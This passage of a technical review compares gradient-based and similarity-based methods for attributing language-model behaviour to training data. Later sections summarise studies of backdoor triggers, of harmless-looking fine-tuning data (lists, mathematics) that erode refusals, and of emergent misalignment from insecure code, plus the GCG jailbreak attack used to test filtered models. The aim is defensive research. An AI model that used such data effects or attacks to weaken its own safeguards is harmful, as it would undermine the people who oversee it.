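score = (1/λ) × [g′ · g − average over training samples i of (g′ · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g) / (λ + |gᵢ|²)]

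Here λ is the damping term. The formula subtracts a correction from the plain dot product, and this correction can be very small. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples whose gradients are all perpendicular to each other. For any one sample, 999 terms in the average are zero, so the correction is at most a thousandth of the dot product. If each gradient has a squared length of 100 and λ is 0.01, the exact inverse would reduce the score by 91 per cent, while DataInf reduces it by only 0.1 per cent.

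In this symmetrical case, both formulas still rank the samples in the same order. In general, DataInf should behave much like a dot product if gradients are nearly perpendicular. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that the cosine between the two methods' scores was typically above 0.95.

### What influence functions estimate in a network that has not converged

Most large networks stop training before they reach the minimum that the influence function assumes. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, fixes such as damping change what the formula estimates, so the estimate no longer corresponds to the effect of leaving a sample out and retraining.

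*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proposes a different quantity that the influence function formula does approximate, called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens if we adjust the trained model, without repeating its training, so that one sample counts for less. The adjustment keeps the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their current values.

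Retraining without a sample can change a model very differently from adjusting the finished model to remove the sample's effect. Suppose a sample used early in training pushed the model towards one of two equally good solutions. If we retrain without it, the model may end up at the other solution, with quite different predictions. But adjusting the finished model leaves it at the solution it has already reached, so the sample seems to matter very little.

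Wei and colleagues use a similar but more ordinary standard, which they call further training. They continue training the finished model on the full data, do the same without one sample, and compare the results. They use the full-data run as the baseline instead of the original model because a model that hasn't converged changes during further training even if no sample is missing. They also average over many random data orders. This test suits the common case where a developer publishes a finished model but not its checkpoints or training code.

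In the two-parameter example from the section on gradient products, the loss curves ten times as much along sample A's gradient as along sample B's. The scores for A and B are 4 and 2 with the dot product, and 0.4 and 2 with the inverse curvature. The table shows the approximate effect of leaving each sample out of further training, apart from a factor that is the same for both. Its last two columns give the cosine between these effects and each method's scores.

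| Steps of further training | Effect of A | Effect of B | Cosine with dot products | Cosine with inverse-curvature scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The dot product is accurate at first and becomes less accurate as training continues, while the influence function improves. The experiments only partly followed this pattern. Wei and colleagues used an image classifier, BERT fine-tuned to recognise positive film reviews, and small networks trained on four tabular datasets. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training samples one at a time and averaged the results over 100 orderings of the training data.

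The dot product and the cosine were most accurate after a small amount of further training and then became less accurate, as in the example. The dot product was generally better than the cosine. DataInf behaved like these two methods. Influence functions calculated with iterative methods stayed about equally accurate or improved with more training, but never matched the dot product's best accuracy.

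All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. Wei and colleagues concede that gradient-based scores may not resemble further training at all for either. Averaging over more data orders increased agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20. Some of the apparent error in smaller tests may therefore be noise in the measured effects.

### Why Li and colleagues think influence functions fail

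Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested four scores on the 7-billion-parameter chat models Llama-2 and Mistral. The scores were the plain gradient product, DataInf, LiSSA (an iterative approximation of the influence function) and hidden-state similarity, which here compares the final hidden states at the last token. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on data of known types, then checked whether each score found the training samples of the same type as the target.

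The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked sample was of the right type for Llama-2. In the harmful-data tests, the target was a harmful answer, and the training data contained 20 harmful samples and either 20 or 230 harmless ones. The backdoor tests used hidden trigger phrases that make a model give harmful answers, and a sample was of the right type if it had the same trigger as the target.

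| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 samples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 samples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 types | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, 10 types | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 types | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
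| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Hidden-state similarity performed best in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, but it was less reliable at finding all the relevant samples. With 20 harmful samples among 250, its top-ranked sample for Mistral was almost always harmful, but only 16 per cent of its top 20 were.

Li and colleagues also trained models only on the samples each method had selected, because finding samples of the same type doesn't prove that those samples influenced the answer most. For emotions and sentence transformations, the models trained on samples chosen by hidden-state similarity were more accurate. For arithmetic, all the methods did about as well as training on the full dataset.

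The gradient product's accuracy was 0.1 per cent, lower than the 8 per cent expected from picking a sample at random. This is probably because a few harmless samples with very long gradients ranked first for almost every target. Cosine similarity would have reduced this problem, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

They propose three causes for the failure, one of which is error in approximating the inverse curvature. They argue that for LoRA the curvature matrix is close to zero in most directions, so with damping its inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. The influence function would then be almost the same as the plain gradient product, which fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA.

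But the inverse can look like the identity matrix in a picture of all its entries and still change the scores considerably, because the scores depend on the curvature in the directions of the gradients. With damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a direction with no curvature and 1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.9. If the curvature matrix is built from the training gradients, as in DataInf, none of those gradients lies in a direction with no curvature.

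Another proposed cause is that it's hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged. At successive checkpoints, the accuracy of the gradient-based scores fluctuated and was often poor, while hidden-state similarity stayed accurate. DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with the gradient product's. These results show that the gradient-based scores depend heavily on the checkpoint, but not whether lack of convergence is the reason.

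Li and colleagues consider the third cause the most fundamental. Influence functions measure changes in the parameters, which needn't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, as fine-tuning it on harmful data. But the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0.24 per cent to 0.48 per cent with the harmless data and to 90.95 per cent with the harmful data.

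This measurement is a good reason not to judge a sample by how far it moves the parameters. It's a weaker objection to influence functions, which also account for the direction of the change by multiplying it by the target's gradient.

Vitel and Chhabra reply that Li and colleagues used the standard implementations, which average the scores over all layers. They argue that choosing layers better and combining their scores in a better way can improve on this default. On Mistral, voting instead of averaging greatly improved the filtering of mislabelled samples, so averaging plausibly explains part of the failure. But their evidence comes mainly from mislabelled data and types of exercises, so it's unclear how much gradient-based scores could improve at finding harmful samples or backdoors.

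### DATE-LM compares the scores on practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes the cosine version that Li and colleagues left out. It is a benchmark for selecting training data, finding toxic or biased samples, and tracing facts to the samples that support them. It also includes methods that don't estimate influence, such as hidden-state similarity, the keyword search formula BM25 and classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text.

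The toxicity task uses a score to find fewer than 100 unsafe samples among about 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data also contain refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe samples in style.

In earlier tests, the supporting samples shared many words with the question, so a keyword search could find them easily. To avoid this in the fact-tracing task, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting samples with similar but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and trained the model on the resulting false facts.

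The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B. The toxicity results are areas under the precision–recall curve, where random ranking would score about 0.01 or less. The fact results are the share of supporting samples in the top 50.

| Method | Toxicity | Toxicity with refusals | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
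| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.236 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |

DataInf's results are almost the same as the dot product's, and EK-FAC's are only slightly better. Switching from the dot product to the cosine helps much more. The dot product was usually better than the cosine in the final-model-only study, but the two studies measure different things. Gradient length helps to predict how far a training step will change the loss, but it makes it harder to recognise samples of a certain type.

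The refusals made every gradient-based score and hidden-state similarity much worse, but hardly affected the classifier. A classifier is therefore the better tool for someone who only wants to remove unsafe text. Jiao and colleagues did confirm that attribution can be useful here, since retraining without the 30 samples that LESS ranked as most toxic made the model safer.

The clearest evidence for gradients comes from tests on facts. With Pythia-1B, the gradient cosine found 49 per cent of the supporting samples and hidden-state similarity found 38 per cent, but with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both found about 63 per cent. In the earlier kind of test, which did not replace names, the simple methods often did better than the gradient-based ones.

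### Can one method stand in for another?

Checking a proxy score against an established influence method takes much less computation than retraining, but methods that use the same gradients can make the same mistakes. In the harmful-data test by Li and colleagues, LiSSA agreed closely with the gradient product, and both almost always picked the wrong sample. If two scores disagree, either could be the better one.

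*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods. Four use gradients: plain, scaled to length 1, adjusted for Adam, and adjusted for curvature with DataInf's formula. Three use hidden states or attention patterns, two use separate embedding models, and three use word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, and scored 1,000 training samples for each of the 35 model-task pairs.

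They measured agreement in three ways. The first compares which samples each method represents as similar. The second is the rank correlation between the methods' scores for a given target. The third, which they call cross-method predictability, tests how well one method's scores predict which of two training samples another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

Methods of different kinds agreed poorly. Predictability exceeded 65 per cent only between methods of the same kind and between word overlap and embedding models. Rank correlations between gradients and embeddings were negligible. These patterns were similar across models, so they probably don't depend on one unusual setup. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a method that takes little compute can replace one that takes a lot only if both are of the same kind.

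Even this may be too optimistic, because predictability between the gradient products and the curvature-based score was high but their rank correlation was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth explain that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual samples but not on the ranking of the whole dataset. However, one of their rank correlations, Kendall's, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value near zero means the methods disagree on which of two samples matters more about as often as they agree.

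A different explanation follows from how they measured predictability. For each target, they fitted a classifier whose only input is the difference between two samples' scores under the first method. Such a classifier can do little more than copy that method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75 per cent could therefore mean that the methods agree on 75 per cent of the pairs, a Kendall correlation of +0.5, or disagree on 75 per cent, a correlation of −0.5. High predictability together with an average correlation near zero suggests that the order is mostly the same for some targets and mostly reversed for others. Anyone using the cheap score would then have to compute some of the expensive scores for each target to find out which applies.

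The result also conflicts with Wei and colleagues' finding that DataInf gives nearly the same scores as a dot product. Different damping or implementations could explain the conflict. The study included no retraining to check the scores, so it doesn't show which method is right.

### Choosing a score for a purpose

A plain gradient dot product is usually enough to predict the effect of one or a few training steps, as long as it accounts for the optimizer. In the final-model-only study, it tracked the effects of short further training better than the influence functions did. Cosine similarity is the wrong choice here because it ignores gradient length.

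Curvature becomes more useful when we want to trace something a model learned over a long training run. Sindlinger and colleagues provide the best evidence for this in language models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any of the sentences they could find that used a certain grammatical construction. They tested only on examples that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the ability came from the removed sentences. A good score should therefore rank those sentences near the top. They repeated the experiment with sentences that support individual facts.

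K-FAC was the best of three gradient-based scores on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, was the best on facts. The score without curvature was consistently the weakest. All three were scaled so that gradient length doesn't matter.

With gradient-based scores, up to 86 per cent of the top ten samples contained the construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30 per cent did for pronouns such as "himself", where BM25 reached 100 per cent. BM25 also matched the best gradient-based score on one type of question but did worse on the other two constructions and on facts, where even the best gradient-based score reached only 35 per cent. Each model was trained only once and all were small, so the advantage of curvature might be different in larger models.

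Simple similarity often does just as well for selecting training data. DATE-LM tested this in two settings. In the first, a 1-billion-parameter model continued pretraining from an early or a later checkpoint on selected web texts. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned for one of three tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent (averaged over seven tests for pretraining) and computation relative to random selection.

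| Selection method | Pretraining, early | Pretraining, later | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 47.5 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 4.3–6 |
| Weighted hidden-state similarity | – | – | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
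| LESS | – | – | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.7 | 50.6 | – | – | – | 1.07 |

In pretraining, the gradient cosine did not do meaningfully better than BM25, and a classifier that rates how educational a text is did slightly better than both. In fine-tuning, neither gradient-based method beat random selection on any of the three tests. Three random selections gave MMLU scores between 59.4 and 60.9, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. LESS clearly beat random selection in its original experiments, but those used an older model, Llama-2-7B, and different data. These results are a reason to compare gradient-based selection with random selection and hidden-state similarity on your own data before using it.

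Hidden-state similarity or a specialised classifier is a better starting point than gradients for finding samples of a known type. Gradients are more promising when the relevant samples are worded differently from the target, as in the test with false facts. None of these scores can replace a direct check of how the model would have turned out without certain samples. MAGIC can provide that check for a few targets if the model is small enough to retrain.

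## Do similar gradients mean similar content?

LESS (Xia et al.) argues that gradient similarity finds training samples that exercise the same skill as the target. Other researchers think it mostly matches surface form, such as the format, length and wording of the answers. The two explanations are hard to separate because samples that exercise the same skill usually look alike. For example, tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple choice.

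In one example from Xia and colleagues, the target is a Bengali question about a short passage. Keyword search and hidden-state similarity both picked Bengali samples from other tasks (filling in missing words and detecting hate speech). LESS picked an English sample that also asked a question about a passage. This is evidence that LESS doesn't simply match the language, but the two samples share a format as well as a skill, so either could explain the match.

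### Varying the task and the format separately

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats. They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). The seven formats fall into three classes:

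- a binary choice, either True/False or Yes/No
- four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- JSON, a structured data format

Combining them gives 35 datasets, and any two can share a task, a format or neither. Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each dataset, leaving out the embedding and output layers. They compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients with one from each dataset.

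These averages aren't directly comparable, because individual gradients are noisier in some datasets than in others. Suppose each gradient, scaled to length 1, is √c times a direction shared by its whole dataset plus independent noise. Two examples from the same dataset then have an average cosine of c. For examples from datasets A and B, the average is √(c_A × c_B) times the cosine between the two shared directions. Dividing by the square root recovers that cosine:

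corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A × c_B)

If the average cosine is 0.25 within A, 0.16 within B and 0.08 between them, the corrected cosine is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

Sharing a task made almost no difference to the corrected cosine. It was near 0 for datasets with the same task in different format classes, and for the 280 pairs that shared neither task nor format class, it averaged −0.001 and never exceeded 0.03. For different tasks with the same answer format, it was near 0.4.

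The pattern held throughout training. Kim and colleagues tested ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, spanning 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and ten of Pythia. They also tested OLMo after each later stage of training, three sizes of OLMo from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

Some of the similarity may arise because the model is still learning the answer format. Suppose a model gives each of the options A, B, C and D a probability of 0.1 and some other word the remaining 0.6. The token residuals for the answers A and B then have a dot product of +0.20, because training on either answer moves probability from the other word to an option. If the model already gives each option a probability of 0.25, the dot product is −0.25, because each answer can gain probability only from the other options. Format learning is unlikely to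 be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in instruction-tuned models, which should mostly follow the format already.

Kim and colleagues left out the embedding and output layers so that shared answer tokens couldn't cause the similarity. This works only partly, because the error signal reaching the layers below still depends on the answer token's row in the output layer. Two answers of "True" can therefore produce similar error signals throughout the model. But the averages also include pairs with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4, so identical tokens probably don't explain the whole effect.

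The test is also not very informative about individual examples, because each comparison averages 4,096 pairs. If every format uses the same 64 questions, only 64 of these pairs match a question with its own rewritten version. Even if all 64 had a cosine of 0.5, they would add only 0.008 to the average before the correction. The result shows that two sets of mathematics questions needn't have similar gradients on the whole, but two questions about the same fact still might.

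### The formats that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had selected in its original experiments. Xia and colleagues had published three selections for each target, each containing the top 5 per cent of the collection (13,533 samples). Kim and colleagues labelled the answer formats with simple rules, which matched hand-assigned labels for 27 of 30 samples. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

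| Target | Answer format of the target | Share of the collection | Over-representation in the selection | Share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Reasoning chain | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

For all three targets, LESS selected more samples in the target's own format than random selection would. The rules for identifying formats miss many reasoning chains, but under a broader definition, LESS still selected 1.7 times as many matching samples for BBH as random selection would.

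The ratio of 3.7 for MMLU is less dramatic than it looks. LESS selected about 18 per cent of the available letter answers, compared with 5 per cent of the whole collection, even though the target consists entirely of letter answers. The larger change was in long answers, which fell from 68 per cent of the collection to roughly 14 per cent of the selection. The MMLU selection therefore seems to match the target's answers more in length than in exact format.

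Matching the format can also be useful, because a model that has practised answering with a single letter may well score higher on a test that requires one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and dispute only the explanation for LESS's gains. They also limit their conclusion to fine-tuning examples, and the test covers only English questions. A direct follow-up would put the whole collection into one format and check whether LESS then selects by content.

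Wording matters too, since Gu and colleagues found that rewording the validation examples changes which training data LESS selects.

### How answer length enters

Answer length affects the score partly through the length of the gradient. Xia and colleagues describe a simple model in which each token's gradient is a direction s, shared by the whole answer, plus independent noise. Averaging over T tokens leaves s unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by T:

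average squared length of the gradient = |s|² + (squared length of one token's noise)/T

If s has length 1 and the noise in each token's gradient has a squared length of 100, a one-token answer has a gradient of length about 10 and a 100-token answer has one of length about 1.4. For a target whose gradient is s, both answers have an average dot product of 1, but the standard deviation is ten times as large for the short answer. Short answers therefore fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

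The cosine removes the difference in gradient length, but in this model it favours long answers instead. The typical cosine with the target is 0.10 for the short answer and 0.71 for the long one, because averaging removes most of the long answer's noise. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens in a text are related.

When LESS used the cosine, it selected longer answers for target tasks whose own answers are longer. The selected answers averaged 15 tokens for MMLU, where answers are single letters, 44 for TydiQA, where they are short phrases, and 101 for BBH, where they are reasoning chains. Random selection averaged 105 tokens, so LESS shows no general preference for long answers. The cosine therefore prevents short answers from dominating every selection, but length still matters as part of the format.

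The length of the target's answer may also matter. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used LESS to select data for seven benchmarks at once. Average influence scores were highest for MMLU, which has the shortest answers, and more of the selected samples scored highest for MMLU than for any other benchmark. Yet with 10 per cent of the data, accuracy on MMLU was 64.7 per cent with LESS and 64.9 per cent with random selection.

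Across six of the benchmarks, the correlation between answer length and average score was −0.77. This is weak evidence, because six unrelated points would give a correlation at least this strong about 7 per cent of the time, and the calculation leaves out IFEval, the one benchmark that didn't fit the pattern. Across individual validation examples, the correlation was only −0.08. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may bias a gradient's direction as well as its length, but conclude that answer length explains only part of the differences between benchmarks.

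A selection method can correct for these differences, whatever their cause. Dai and colleagues rescale the scores for each validation example to have the same mean and spread, then repeatedly add the training sample that most helps the least-represented target. With 10 per cent of the data, average accuracy was 46.0 per cent, compared with 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for random selection.

Length has a similar effect on sampled responses. Standard GRPO averages the contributions of a response's tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight that it would have in a 100-token response with the same advantage. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how this gives short correct responses more reinforcement than long ones, and short wrong responses more punishment. Training only on correct responses therefore tends to shorten a model's answers,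 while training only on wrong ones tends to lengthen them.

### Why pretraining data can look different

Studies of pretraining data seem to support the opposite view. Kim and colleagues cite two that found increasingly abstract relationships between influential documents and a model's output: the 2023 EK-FAC study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, and *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis and colleagues (2025).

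These findings can be consistent with the format results because the studies compare different things. Kim and colleagues compare the gradients of short answers to fine-tuning questions. In the binary and four-option formats, the answer has little content beyond the choice itself. A pretraining document has no separate answer, and its gradient is computed from the loss on all its tokens. Pretraining samples are also often sequences of equal length.

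The scores differ as well. Kim and colleagues use plain cosines, while both pretraining studies use EK-FAC, which includes the inverse curvature. This can reduce the weight of features that many samples share. Suppose half of all samples use a given format and one in a hundred covers a given topic. Each sample's gradient has a component of 3 along its format's direction and 1 along its topic's direction, and all these directions are perpendicular. If we treat each direction separately and use the average squared gradient as its curvature, the curvature is 9/2 = 4.5 for the format and 1/100 = 0.01 for the topic.

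| Pair of samples | Plain dot product | With inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, different topic | 9 | 9/4.5 = 2 |
| Same topic, different format | 1 | 1/0.01 = 100 |

The same gradients thus favour format under one score and topic under the other. We don't know whether this happens in real models, because Kim and colleagues didn't test scores that use curvature.

The evidence of abstraction in pretraining data is also limited. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues' own retraining experiments show that influential text can be only loosely related to a fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France,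 and 19 per cent mentioned both. An overlapping 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

Their grammar experiments found more meaningful indirect relationships. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself", although it contains no reflexive pronoun. For words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question, about 30 per cent of the retrieved sentences with the right construction used a different word of the same type, compared with less than 3 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". How far influence extends beyond the exact wording therefore depends on what the model is learning.

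### When form itself affects safety

The form of training data can change a model's behaviour, so gradient-based scores aren't necessarily wrong if gradients match form. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) studied harmless fine-tuning data that make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused all the harmful requests in their test, and two collections of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, with obviously harmful material removed.

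Their method uses ten harmful requests, each with both a harmful answer and a safe one. It averages the gradients of the harmful answers and those of the safe answers, using only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a refusal usually becomes apparent. The score of a candidate is:

score = similarity to the harmful answers − similarity to the safe answers

He et al. fine-tuned the model on 100 selected samples, then gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that a GPT-3.5 grader gave the highest harmfulness rating, averaged over five runs.

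| Training samples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Highest hidden-state similarity | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Highest gradient similarity to harmful answers only | 46.6 | 4.9 |
| Lowest gradient similarity to harmful answers only | 53.1 | 47.9 |

The harmless samples with the highest gradient scores in Alpaca did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which led to a rate of 65.8 per cent. But ranking samples only by their similarity to harmful answers worked badly. In Dolly, the least similar samples did far more damage than the most similar ones, plausibly because harmful and safe answers to the same requests share a topic and vocabulary. Subtracting a sample's similarity to the safe answers from its similarity to the harmful ones removes much of what the answers share and leaves the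 difference between answering and refusing.

When He and colleagues used illegal activities as the harmful examples, 45 of the top 100 samples from Alpaca asked for a list. When they used hate speech instead, 32 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions.

He and colleagues then tested whether these forms were harmful in themselves. Training on 100 random list samples gave a rate of 39.4 per cent, and on 100 random mathematics samples, 56.3 per cent. In the most direct test, they rewrote the answers in the 100 random Alpaca samples as lists, for example by putting "1." at the start. This raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent, although the content was essentially the same. They suggest that the model learns from such samples to begin with something other than a refusal.

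Format is therefore a cause of the damage here, and the gradients correctly reflected it. They also differed in a useful way between samples of the same kind. Within GSM8K, the 100 highest-scoring samples gave a rate of 53.4 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for random samples and 19.4 per cent for the lowest-scoring ones. The rate for the lowest-scoring samples varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

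### Tracing insecure code to harmful answers

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gradients of the insecure code resemble those of the harmful answers.

They used a simplified LoRIF that omits the curvature correction and computes gradients only in the last four transformer layers. They scored 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched samples of secure code by their average similarity to the fine-tuned model's harmful answers. The table shows the AUC for ranking insecure samples above secure ones, where 0.5 is chance.

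| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The two sets of code look so similar that differences in format probably don't explain the high score on Mistral. The result for Qwen is much weaker. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to score the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher.

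The fine-tuned models had also trained on the insecure code but not on the secure code. Part of the similarity could arise because the insecure code and the model's own answers are both familiar to the model. Repeating the test with a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help rule this out. The scores before fine-tuning were close to chance or below it, so this test also gives no evidence that the method could have flagged the insecure code in advance.

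### Filtering a large fine-tuning dataset

Reddy and colleagues also used their method to filter Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 samples. They computed the gradients with a Qwen3 model that has only 0.6 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20 per cent of samples most similar to a set of 43,469 unsafe answers and called the result SafeTulu.

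The table shows the percentage of the time that an attack called GCG made the trained models give harmful answers. GCG searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. Every filter removed 20 per cent of the data, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Trained model | All data | Random removal | Filter using a language model's safety ratings | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
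|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model, and accuracy on general tests mostly stayed close to that of training on all the data. It also did best against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. These results come from actual training runs, so they are stronger evidence than the code experiment that the filter is useful. The comparison with safety ratings somewhat favours SafeTulu, because the safety-rating filter worked better on Llama 3.2 1B when it removed only 10 per cent of the data, with a rate of 35.0. Removing 40 per cent by gradients raised the rate to 39.0, so the gradient filter evidently starts to discard data that help safety.

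Some of the removed samples look harmless. In one mathematics collection, samples with a Python error message were 1.7 times as common among the removed samples as among the kept ones. The filter also removed many simple requests to write a Python function, and even some refusals of harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they stress that these patterns don't establish a cause.

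Length alone doesn't explain which samples the gradient filter removed. The removed samples were clearly shorter than the kept ones in 6 of the 11 main parts of the dataset, about the same length in most of the others and longer in one. The safety-rating filter removed 15.4 to 15.6 per cent of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient filter removed between 7.9 and 19.4 per cent, so the gradient filter made distinctions that the safety-rating filter did not. But Reddy and colleagues never varied the format of the answers while keeping their content the same. Rewriting some of the removed answers in another format, as He and colleagues did with lists, would show whether removing them makes the model safer because of their content or their format.
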